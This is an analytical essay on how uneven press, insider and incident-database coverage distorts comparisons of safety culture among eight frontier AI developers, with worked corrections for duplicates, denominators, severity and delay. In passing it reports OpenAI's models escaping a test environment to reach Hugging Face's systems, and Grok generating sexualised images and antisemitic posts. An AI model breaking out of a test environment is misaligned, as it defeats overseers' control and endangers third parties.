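# Uneven media and insider coverage of frontier AI developers

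## The companies and the kinds of evidence about their inner workings

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Much of what outsiders know about how such a company handles danger comes from insider accounts. An insider account is information about a company's internal conduct from a current or former worker, who may speak by name, talk to a reporter anonymously, leak a document or testify in court. Workers have given many such accounts of some developers and almost none of others. The visibility gap is the difference between companies in how much of their internal conduct becomes public, and it makes their records harder to compare than they look.

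Public evidence about internal conflicts is among the most plentiful for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and among the scarcest for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI companies by an independent nonprofit, covers OpenAI's treatment of internal critics. It lists resignations over safety, disputes over contracts that let the company take back departing workers' equity, and a June 2024 campaign for a "right to warn" the public. In the most recent case listed, OpenAI fired an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January 2026 after she had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI gave sexual discrimination as the reason. The Institute knew of no new public case of whistleblowing or retaliation at OpenAI between the index's summer and winter 2025 editions. Its researchers found no public record of whistleblowers,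 retaliation, contract disputes or leaks at DeepSeek.

OpenAI may be a much worse place than DeepSeek to raise a safety concern, as their entries suggest. But DeepSeek's entry would also be empty if its staff had the same disputes and nobody outside heard of them, or if reports in Chinese never reached the people compiling an index in English. Treating a higher count as evidence of more problems when it partly reflects more looking or more reporting is called detection bias, and it can affect counts of news stories as much as counts of whistleblowers.

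### The eight developers

The comparison covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI units, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Legal form and ownership affect what outsiders learn about a company, since they determine what it must file publicly and what promises its staff can hold it to. Size matters because each additional person who knows of a problem is another possible source.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Since a restructuring in October 2025, its business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The company's origin matters for leaks. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a newsletter column from June 2024, argued that OpenAI had made itself more prone to staff protest than other technology giants by starting as a lab devoted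 to building artificial general intelligence safely. Palazzolo's *OpenAI* (2026), an organisation chart last updated in July, gave the company's size as roughly 4,500 employees. That figure may already have been out of date, because Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) had relayed in March a Financial Times report that OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 within the year. The number in late 2026 is probably somewhere in between.

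Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is also a public benefit corporation. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US securities regulator before its shares began trading in November, describes an unusual split of control. A trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. The headcount in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) is for 30 September and comes from the registration filing. As a listed company, Anthropic must keep reporting to investors, so some facts about it will become public without any worker taking a risk.

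Several of the others are AI units, meaning the part of a larger company that builds its frontier models. Google DeepMind is part of Google, which Alphabet owns. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has its own AI units, and the cloud business of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models. All three parents are ordinary for-profit companies. They report staff numbers for the whole group, which aren't useful here because most of those employees don't work on frontier AI.

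xAI is the hardest to keep track of. Elon Musk's company registered in Nevada in March 2023, became a benefit corporation the next month and gave up that status in May 2024. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026 in a deal that valued it at about $250 billion. SpaceX then went public in June, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter whose author expects OpenAI to follow in 2027. The AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported. By October Musk was promising yet another name, SpaceXSI, an announcement covered by Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. "xAI" remains the most useful label, because the older accounts carry it.

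The remaining two companies are DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, which came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Future of Life Institute describes OpenAI's legal structure in several paragraphs, but its whole entry for each of these two is "For-profit company".

Good current headcounts are easy to find only for OpenAI and Anthropic. For the other six, the right entry is "unknown" until someone produces a figure for the AI unit itself. The same rule applies to a matched comparison, in which researchers ask the same question about the same practice at every company and record "unknown" where there is no evidence.

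### Safety culture

Safety culture is how an organisation actually treats risk, bad news and people who raise concerns, which its written policies may not reveal. Meta's whistleblowing policy, for example, scores 4.7 out of 10 on the Future of Life Institute's scale, not far behind OpenAI's 5.4. Yet Meta also won an emergency arbitration ruling that bars a former policy director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir of the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

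Practice is much harder to observe than policy. The Institute's standard for a good culture includes an anonymised survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Such a survey would be excellent evidence because it would put the same question to all staff instead of relying on someone brave enough to speak up, but the Institute's entries cite none for any company. The standard also treats a scarcity of public leaks as a good sign, on the reasoning that a healthy company deals with issues internally. That may be true, but leaks can also be scarce because staff are frightened or because no reporter has ever contacted them.

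### How an internal problem becomes public

Evidence about practice arrives by roughly six routes, and each has its own obstacles.

A worker who speaks by name must notice the problem, accept the risk to career and equity, and either be free of any contract that forbids speaking or be willing to break it. In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. OpenAI had also asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid workers or former workers to criticise the company. Platformer noted that the protest came with few specifics. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the organisers, made a single concrete complaint in the New York Times, that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of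 GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The coverage of a protest by thirteen people therefore gave outsiders one event to check. The letter is decent evidence of distrust and of restrictive contracts, but poor evidence of how many things had gone wrong.

Anonymity reduces the risk to the worker, but a reporter still has to know the source, believe the story and, at a careful outlet, confirm it elsewhere. Anonymous accounts are therefore more likely to be published about companies that reporters already cover closely. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its AI had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, The Information ran a piece on why the episode had spooked employees. A newsroom with no contacts at DeepSeek could not have produced a similar piece about that company that week, however worried DeepSeek's employees were.

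For a document to leak, someone with access must risk exposure and an outlet must verify that the document is genuine. In July 2025, Business Insider obtained internal messages about "Project Skippy", in which xAI asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations so that its chatbot, Grok, could learn to recognise emotions. Nolan (2026) described a leaked copy of Anthropic's share prospectus in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* on 29 September, and the company filed the document publicly on 26 October. A tally of leaks would count these two cases equally, but the prospectus was going to be published anyway and the leak revealed it four weeks early, while xAI was never obliged to publish the Skippy messages.

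Court records are the hardest kind of evidence to obtain. Someone needs a claim that a court will hear, the money to pursue it and no arbitration clause that forces it into private proceedings, and then a judge has to leave the records open. But witnesses testify under oath, and the other side can respond. The filing that starts a case is still only an allegation, so a count of a company's misconduct based on filings can include claims that are later dismissed. A DeepMind engineer has claimed before a UK employment tribunal that Google unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its military AI work for Israel, and Google disputes his account. In a different case, Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee at Google UK, alleged retaliation for whistleblowing, and the judge dismissed all three of her claims.

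Executives and lawyers decide what a company discloses, except where the law requires disclosure. Required disclosures can reveal facts that no leaker has. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, highlighted Anthropic's statement that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. Voluntary disclosure is less complete. Five of the eight developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 questionnaire, and Z.ai skipped the section on whistleblowing. Changes recorded in public filings can also go unnoticed. xAI still told a court in May 2025 that it was a benefit corporation, a year after it had dropped that status, and the change was not reported in the news until August.

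Outside evaluators need a company's permission to examine anything beyond its publicly available products. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The protocols cover disputes, discussions with employees, and waiting periods before publication. If the scheme works, the public will learn of faults at OpenAI that would remain unknown at a company without one. The visibility gap would then widen as a result of a decision that is to OpenAI's credit.

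### Accounts seen and problems that occurred

All of these obstacles can go into one number. The disclosure probability is the chance that a given internal problem becomes publicly known. Then, on average:

**accounts seen = problems that occurred × disclosure probability**

Suppose two companies each have 20 internal problems of similar seriousness, and we count each problem once no matter how many articles cover it. If a problem at the first company has a 30% chance of becoming public, we should expect the public to learn of 20 × 0.30 = 6 problems. If the chance at the second is 3%, we should expect 20 × 0.03 = 0.6. On average, the first company would have ten times as many publicly known problems, even though neither company behaved better than the other.

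If problems surface independently of one another, the second company has a 54% chance (0.97 to the power of 20) of having no accounts of its problems, while the first company's chance is below one in a thousand. Having many accounts of one company and none of another, as with OpenAI and DeepSeek, is therefore an ordinary result of equal conduct under unequal disclosure, and an equally ordinary result of unequal conduct.

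Modest differences between companies can compound into a tenfold difference in disclosure, without extraordinary secrecy at either one. Suppose a problem becomes public only if a worker decides to talk, a reporter takes an interest, and the outlet confirms the story. If each step happens 67% of the time at one company, 30% of its problems become public (0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67). If each step happens 31% of the time at another, only 3% do, even though each step is only a little less than half as likely as at the first.

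Headcount similarly affects how likely a problem is to become public. If each person who knows about a problem has a 1% chance of talking, a problem known to ten people comes out about 10% of the time, and one known to fifty about 40% of the time. The likelihood depends on how many people know, and total staff is a rough proxy for that. A large company that keeps its teams apart may have fewer potential sources for a given problem than a small one where staff share information freely.

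The identity assumes that every problem at a company has the same chance of surfacing, but serious ones probably surface more often because they anger more people and interest more reporters. It also assumes that every account is true, but the Bing and Woodall cases show that some accounts are disputed and some fail. The larger difficulty is that an outsider sees only the number of accounts. Six accounts could come from 8 problems with a 75% chance of disclosure, 20 with a 30% chance, or 200 with a 3% chance. Choosing among these requires an estimate of the disclosure probability that does not come from the count itself.

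## Count the record and correct the counts

The most useful count of press coverage by company comes from *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), a study of whether chatbots play down the controversies of the companies that make them. To find bad news about each company, Finke and Casper collected New York Times articles and the most upvoted links on Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, from April 2024 to April 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then matched each item to the company it concerned most and scored it from 0 to 10 for how much it could damage the company's reputation and, separately, for how controversial it was.

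| Company | Stories | Average reputational risk | Average controversy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 775 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Google | 755 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Meta | 419 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Anthropic | 405 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| xAI | 99 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek | 99 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Alibaba | 25 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

OpenAI had about eight times as many stories as xAI or DeepSeek and 31 times as many as Alibaba. Finke and Casper dropped Z.ai because it had only 14. The counts include good and neutral news, and several stories can cover one event.

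### How the filter affects the counts

The Times labels its articles by subject, and Finke and Casper kept an article only if it had at least one of nine labels. Two of the nine were for OpenAI ("OpenAI Labs" and "ChatGPT"). Google, Meta, Anthropic and DeepSeek had one each, while xAI and Alibaba had none. An article about xAI was therefore counted only if it also had a more general label, such as "Artificial Intelligence". An article about Grok's behaviour would almost certainly have had that label, but one about xAI's finances might not. The Hacker News search used the names of companies and their chief executives, so it didn't have this gap. xAI's count of 99 is probably somewhat too low, but the published figures don't show by how much.

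The counts for Google and Meta, by contrast, are too high. Any article labelled "Google Inc" got in, and Finke and Casper had Gemini rate how relevant each article was to the company, but not whether it concerned AI. An article about Google's antitrust troubles could therefore count as much as one about DeepMind. Finke and Casper must also have applied a further filter that they do not explain, because their text gives the French company Mistral 40 stories and their table gives it 28. With errors like these, a difference as small as the 20 stories between OpenAI and Google is not meaningful.

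The Chinese companies were a bigger problem. Once Finke and Casper had merged duplicates and kept only the most relevant and damaging stories, they had 10 about DeepSeek and 2 about Alibaba. They added 5 more about DeepSeek and 10 more about Alibaba by hand. One would expect so few from a sample of whatever American editors and English-reading programmers found interesting. Even among English-language outlets, a count based on another newspaper could look quite different. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared coverage in six countries, none of them China, and found that the emphasis on different AI risks varied by country. Within the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use, and left-leaning ones about social, economic and environmental harm.

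Finke and Casper also asked four experts in AI policy and journalism whether they had missed anything. In their request, they gave five controversies as examples, three about OpenAI. The experts suggested 41 stories, 17 of them new. The check was sensible, but people who already follow OpenAI closely will tend to remember stories about OpenAI.

### Google gets the coverage without the insider accounts

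Google had 97% as many stories as OpenAI. Even if half of Google's had nothing to do with AI, it would still have had about 380 AI stories, close to Anthropic's 405. Reporters evidently write about Google often enough to have sources there, so a shortage of press attention can't be the main reason the public knows so much less about the inside of Google's AI work than about OpenAI's. The gap lies mostly in how much the two companies' workers disclose. On the "right to warn" letter, OpenAI's signatories outnumbered Google DeepMind's by eleven to two, though that is only one letter and one of its organisers came from OpenAI.

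xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba get little coverage of any kind, so for them a lack of reporters could be explanation enough.

### Does xAI's bad average hold up?

Four of the companies rank in the opposite order when they are sorted by average reputational risk instead of story count. xAI has the highest average at 6.0, followed by Meta at 5.0, Google at 3.9 and OpenAI at 3.7. OpenAI would therefore look like the worst of the four to someone who measured misconduct by story count and the best to someone who used the averages.

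But selective coverage skews the averages. The press will cover almost anything OpenAI does, including minor product updates, and may write about a less famous company only when something has gone badly wrong. Suppose two companies each generate 10 serious stories that would score 8 and 90 minor ones that would score 2. If the press publishes all 100 stories about the first company, its average is 2.6. If the press publishes all 10 serious stories about the second company but only 9 of the minor ones, that company's average is 5.2, so it looks twice as bad as the first even though their records are identical.

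Little coverage doesn't seem to be the main reason for xAI's high score, because other companies with little coverage don't score high. DeepSeek has as many stories as xAI and averages 2.5. Alibaba averages 1.5 on 25 stories, and Mistral averages 0.5 on 28. DeepSeek and Alibaba are imperfect controls, since their scores would omit misconduct that only the Chinese press reported, but this problem doesn't apply to Mistral.

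Bringing xAI's average down to OpenAI's 3.7 would take about 134 missing mild stories with a score of 2, more than the 99 xAI stories already counted. Even if every missing story scored zero, it would take 62. The lack of a newspaper label might account for some missing stories, but probably not all of them.

xAI's press seems to have been worse per story than OpenAI's, but it is harder to say what this implies about xAI's safety culture. Gemini judged how embarrassing each story was from little more than the headline, abstract and opening paragraph of a Times article, or the title of a Hacker News link. A controversy score of 6.8 suggests that political arguments about Elon Musk contributed. Stories about his politics mostly aren't evidence about how xAI tests its products, unlike stories about Grok praising Hitler. Gemini might also have favoured Google, which makes it, but this is probably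 a minor worry because Finke and Casper found no sign of models favouring their own makers when grading chatbot answers later in the study.

### Incident databases

Some organisations try to count harms instead of stories. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which covers any "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes how people submit links to media reports, which an editor then reviews. Reports of the same event go into one incident, with tags for the system's developer, its deployer (whoever put it to use) and the people harmed. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, about five per incident. The most active submitters were the database's own current and former editors, so the totals depend heavily on what a few people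 have time to read.

The database is growing quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Harm may have increased, but Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, says closer media scrutiny accounts for part of the increase (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). Falls in the numbers can also mislead. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes a dip in 2022 to limited data collection rather than a real decline in incidents.

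Companies know the most about their own failures but contribute very little to the database. Its founder, McGregor (2026), attributes this to legal risk in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, since a company that documents harm its AI has done may have to give the document to people suing it. OpenAI has nonetheless published some of its own incidents, so its total includes events that another company could have kept private.

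The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a language model to sort the database's entries. *Alleged Developers*, an undated page from an older version of its tracker, lists OpenAI with the highest share, at 14%, followed by Meta at 10%. People who quote these percentages tend to leave out the base, which is all incidents since 2015 whose developer was among the ten most frequently reported. OpenAI's share of all incidents must therefore be lower than 14%. The current tracker, on the initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, covers 1,600 incidents, but its headline findings do not include new shares by developer, so the 14% is best treated as a historical figure.

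A larger problem is that almost half of the incidents on the older page have no known developer. Booth puts the share at more than a third for incidents since 2023. Atherton told him that when a scam circulates on Facebook or Instagram, the report names Meta, and usually nobody finds out which tool the scammer used to make the fake video. Meta's share therefore partly reflects the fakes that circulate on its platforms. Fame probably matters too, because victims and reporters recognise ChatGPT, while a scammer who runs a downloaded model leaves no brand name behind. Companies that release models for anyone to download, as Alibaba does with some versions of Qwen, may be responsible for more of the unknown cases than their tallies suggest.

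An even more basic problem with using the database to compare safety cultures is that most entries describe what users and criminals did with finished products. The MIT AI Risk Initiative classifies only 2% of incidents as having occurred before a system's release, and about half of all incidents as intentional. A company's managers could regularly overrule its safety team without this appearing in the database.

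The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a much larger collection. Its monitor processes news automatically and held about 19,000 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026. One entry, OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026), covers both former xAI employees' criticism of weakened safety measures and the sexualised images that Grok produced. Adding the monitor's incidents to a separate tally of insider accounts would count that criticism twice.

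Media attention also shifts between topics within the OECD's data. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a working paper based on the monitor, sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage while others fade. A company could therefore seem to improve only because the media had stopped covering the kind of harm it typically causes.

None of these collections is fit for comparing companies in its raw form. Five corrections help, and they work best in the order below because a rate is of little use until the count includes the right things.

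### Merge duplicate stories

The AI Incident Database's page for OpenAI has 46 reports on the allegation that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan a shooting at Florida State University, but only 4 on OpenAI's models escaping a test environment and reaching Hugging Face's systems. Counting reports would give the first event more than eleven times the weight of the second, even though the second reveals more about how OpenAI runs dangerous experiments. Merging all reports of the same event into one entry gives each event a weight of one.

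Finke and Casper merged duplicates only among their highest-scoring stories, so OpenAI's 775 stories must cover fewer than 775 separate events. Duplicate insider accounts should also be merged, so that the "right to warn" letter counts once.

Merging can also go too far. The AI Incident Database's *xAI* page treats Grok's production of sexualised images of real people as a single incident with 29 reports. Booth relays an estimate that Grok was making 6,700 such images an hour, and the OECD's entry mentions over a million. The *xAI* page also gives separate entries to a photographer in Arkansas and a sports instructor in Rhode Island, each accused of using Grok to make abusive images of children they knew. One entry can therefore represent one person's alleged abuse or a failure that affects a huge number of people. A count of events will understate such large failures unless a later correction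 accounts for severity.

Some incidents involve the whole industry. One audit found leading chatbots repeating Russian disinformation, and the database records it as a single incident with at least nine AI companies as developers, which adds one to each company's total. It is better to leave such incidents out of a comparison, because they don't show which company is worse and they make the companies look more alike than they are.

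### Separate AI from other business

Much of the press coverage of Google and Meta concerns search, advertising and social media, while nearly all coverage of OpenAI concerns AI. A fair count therefore needs a rule for which events to include, written down before the counting starts and applied to every company. One reasonable rule is to include an event only if it arose from decisions by the people who build, test or release the models.

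That rule keeps Grok's antisemitic posts and the Hugging Face break-in but removes antitrust cases, most scams on Facebook, and some stranger items. In August 2025, for example, xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of stealing trade secrets about Grok. OECD's *xAI Sues Former Engineer for Alleged Theft of Grok AI Trade Secrets* (2025), an entry in its AI monitor, classifies the case as an AI incident on the grounds that violating intellectual property rights is a type of harm. xAI was the alleged victim, but a simple search for incidents involving xAI would add the case to its total.

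A harder case is the allegation in the AI Incident Database that xAI ran 33 methane turbines at its Memphis data centre with a permit for 15. The rule excludes it because it has nothing to do with how a model behaves. Someone could fairly object that a company's attitude to permits is a clue to its attitude to safety rules in general. A researcher who accepts that objection should widen the rule, and must then look just as hard for permit disputes at the other seven companies.

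### Divide by users or staff

A product with more users has more chances to cause harm, so it makes sense to divide product incidents by use, as traffic statisticians divide deaths by miles driven. OpenAI had 7.8 times as many stories as xAI, so xAI had more stories per user if ChatGPT had more than 7.8 times as many users as Grok.

When we compare developers by stories per user, the result depends almost entirely on what "user" means. If, for illustration, ChatGPT has 800 million users and Grok has 50 million, OpenAI has about 1 story per million users (775 ÷ 800) and xAI has about 2 (99 ÷ 50). xAI then looks twice as bad as OpenAI, although its raw count is about an eighth as large. But Grok also posts replies on X, Musk's social network, where people see its output without opening the chatbot. If we count 500 million people on X as users, xAI's rate falls to 0.2 per million and it looks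 five times better than OpenAI.

Published user numbers often make this worse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) measures growth using monthly users for Google's Gemini and weekly users for ChatGPT. The mismatch is harmless for that purpose, but in a comparison between the two companies it would overstate Google's relative popularity, because someone who opens the app once a month is always counted for Gemini but usually not for ChatGPT. Measures of computation have a similar flaw, since Google runs AI on ordinary searches whether or not the person searching wanted it.

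Trout and colleagues tried to find out whether AI is becoming more reliable per unit of use. They built an incident index by averaging four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, disclosures by OpenAI, and disclosures by Anthropic. They built a second index for usage from user numbers, messages, computation and business spending. Incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over that period. When they removed any single series, the 2025 rate was still between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. Three yearly data points can't establish a trend, and the incident index mixes actual harm with attempted misuse that the companies stopped. But the exercise shows that a company's incident count can rise every year while its products get safer to use.

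Only one company's incidents could be matched with its own usage. OpenAI's combined figure for removals, complaints and reports of harmful content rose 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while the number of daily ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so the rate per message fell by about 12%. But as Trout and colleagues note, a company that invests more in detection finds more violations. OpenAI's rate would have looked even lower if it had cut its moderation staff.

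The number of users is the wrong denominator for problems that users had nothing to do with. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, and the danger would have been the same if ChatGPT had had a thousand users. Dividing by hundreds of millions of users makes that incident look negligible. The same problem arises with a decision to skip a safety test or to fire someone who objected.

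Staff is the natural denominator for insider accounts, but the result for OpenAI depends heavily on which headcount is used. With stories as a proxy for insider accounts, OpenAI has 17 per hundred employees if it employs 4,500 people, and 10 if it has already reached the 8,000 it was planning. Anthropic, with 5,300 employees, has about 8. These headcounts are from 2026, but the stories go back to April 2024, so a company that hires quickly will look better on this measure every month, whatever its conduct. Dividing by average headcount over the same period would be fairer.

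LSEG, the data business of the London Stock Exchange, rates companies for investors and gives less weight to controversies at large companies because large companies attract more media attention. In the method it published in 2022 under the Refinitiv brand, a controversy had a weight of 0.33 at a company worth at least $10 billion, 0.67 at one worth between $2 billion and $10 billion, and 1 at anything smaller.

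This weighting would not change the order of Alphabet, Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, because all six are worth far more than $10 billion and would get the same weight. It is sensible for a stock index with thousands of members, but market value is a poor guide to press attention among AI developers. xAI, valued at $250 billion, had only an eighth as many stories as OpenAI.

### Weight by severity

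A chatbot's wrong answer about film times and a chatbot's part in a death shouldn't count equally. The MIT tracker rates ten types of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), using the scale in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*. But experts disagree about the ratings. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated ten incidents for each type of harm, 100 ratings in all. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

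Several language models matched the reviewers' final, agreed ratings at least as well as the reviewers had first matched each other. That makes automated rating practical, but the reviewers' initial agreement was low, and ten incidents are too few to measure agreement precisely. For now, small differences in average severity between companies are best ignored.

Anyone using severity weights must also choose between averages and totals. Multiplying each company's number of stories by its average risk score puts Google first with about 2,940 points, just ahead of OpenAI with 2,870. xAI ranks fifth with about 590, although it has the highest average. The total still mostly measures fame, and the average is still distorted because the press ignores minor news about obscure companies.

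A better method is to count only events above a fixed level of severity. Serious events are the most likely to become public at any company, so differences in coverage distort this count less. In the earlier example, where each company generated 10 serious stories and 90 minor ones, the count is 10 for both, which is correct. MIT's interactive charts let anyone apply such a threshold to the AI Incident Database. But few events remain above the threshold, so a gap of one or two between companies is meaningless. The method also assumes that serious events become public, which is much safer to assume of a public chatbot's behaviour than of a dispute inside a laboratory.

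### Allow for delay

Events can take years to enter the record. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, some of which date from 2020 and 2021. The Florida State University shooting took place in April 2025, but the database did not add the allegation about ChatGPT until more than a year later, after victims' families and their lawyers had come forward. Any count for the most recent year is therefore too low, especially for problems that surface through lawsuits.

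Editors' choices add to the unevenness. The same batch has a large group of incidents from Kosovo because Atherton noticed reports of fake videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred in a country or involved a particular company. A similarly determined search in Chinese might turn up more incidents involving DeepSeek or Alibaba.

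The remedy is to sort events by the date they happened, compare companies over the same years, and treat the latest year as incomplete. MIT's shares go back to 2015, eight years before xAI existed, so Meta had far longer than xAI to accumulate incidents. Finke and Casper's count stops in April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face break-in, and would probably look worse for OpenAI if it had continued through the summer. A comparison made at the end of 2026 is fairest if it uses events from 2024 and 2025, though the figures for 2025 will keep rising for some time.

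## Find out why so much is known about OpenAI

Google gets about as much press as OpenAI, but the people who work on its AI have disclosed far less, so fame can't be the only reason for OpenAI's long public record. Internal conflict can't be the only reason either, because OpenAI had plenty of it for years before the public heard. In September 2017, co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Sam Altman, another co-founder, that they hadn't "been able to fully trust your judgements". In the same email they warned Elon Musk, also a co-founder and a major donor, that he was heading for "unilateral absolute control" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence. The email appears in *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), The Verge's list of exhibits from a lawsuit Musk filed more than six years after the email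 was sent.

Such disputes started to reach the public in quantity only in November 2023, and they have come out through six main channels.

### The board fires Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman as chief executive in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid". Goldman (2024) recalled in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* that hundreds of staff threatened to quit unless Altman came back. He returned after five days, and most of the old board left.

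The board explained very little about why it fired Altman, so reporters looked for the reasons. On 8 December The Washington Post reported that senior employees had complained of psychologically abusive behaviour by Altman, and that their complaints were a major factor in the decision. Fortune (2024) described a quarrel that also came to light after the firing, in which Altman berated a director, Helen Toner, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. A 2025 article in The Atlantic, summarised in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, added that Altman had not been forthcoming with the board about several matters, including a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, a panel that reviews releases.

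Only the breach is directly about how OpenAI handled a risky product. It may be the same episode as Daniel Kokotajlo's complaint about Bing, the one concrete allegation in the coverage of the 2024 open letter. If so, the best safety evidence for two famous protests comes from the same incident.

### The resignations and open letter of 2024

Sutskever, who had led the push to remove Altman, left OpenAI in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had run the Superalignment team with him, left soon after. The team's job was to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. On 17 May Leike posted on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The press also reported that OpenAI had not given the team the computing power it had promised.

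Leike's post is better evidence than most, because he signed it and had run the team he was describing. Some caution is warranted because he was leaving for Anthropic, a competitor. His complaint about computing power is even more useful, because an investigator with access could check it. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced her departure on 22 May. She warned that tech companies can weaken their critics by dividing them, but also pointed out that many colleagues were still working on policy and ethics at OpenAI.

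The open letter followed on 4 June and asked AI companies in general to let workers warn the public about risks without retaliation. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also created an anonymous hotline for staff. Also on 4 June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired in April for leaking, published a 165-page paper on the path to superintelligence and its dangers.

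Platformer recognised a cycle from older technology companies, in which a company hires idealists to build safeguards, executives lose interest, funding shrinks, and some of the idealists go public. At Meta, the cycle led Frances Haugen to become a whistleblower, and Google went through something similar after it fired the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. By this account, much of the 2024 wave was ordinary for Silicon Valley.

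OpenAI had an unusual number of idealists. Many of its early staff came from AI research or safety circles and had joined what was then a noncommercial laboratory. Goldman noted that hundreds of newcomers arrived after ChatGPT's release, often from product, sales and marketing. Hurrying a launch would upset more people in a workforce like that than at a company whose staff had always expected fast launches.

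### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in February 2024 and brought a federal case that August, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying a shared plan to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. The trial opened in late April 2026. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports a trial record of 11 days of live testimony, more than 20 witnesses and hundreds of exhibits.

One of the most damaging exhibits was a 2022 memo from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, headed "Feedback from Mira to Sam". She wrote that "constant panic" about projects, people and goals was causing "chaos and churn". EM360Tech also reports that when she was asked in a video deposition whether she had believed Altman to be honest by autumn 2023, she paused for a long time and answered, "Not always." Musk's lawyers cited eight witnesses who had questioned Altman's honesty. Altman told the court he considered himself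 "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026).

Evidence like this is hard to get without a lawsuit. Murati wrote the memo only for Altman, a year before the board crisis, so she can't have been writing for the press. A court can also compel testimony from people who would never have contacted a reporter. For matters within its scope, a lawsuit raises the probability of disclosure towards 100%.

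The trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI had a narrow scope. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) noted that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did not want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers. The exhibits from the first days are mostly emails from 2015 to 2018 about money, titles and control. The trial therefore revealed more about how Altman treated his colleagues than about how OpenAI tests its models.

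A few of the early emails deal with safety. In October 2015 Altman proposed a "Safety Board" that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. The next month he suggested bylaws requiring the board's consent to release technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and he wanted the researchers' employment contracts to mention the rule. Anyone can now compare OpenAI's later conduct with these proposals, but outsiders have no similar emails from the founders of DeepSeek or Z.ai.

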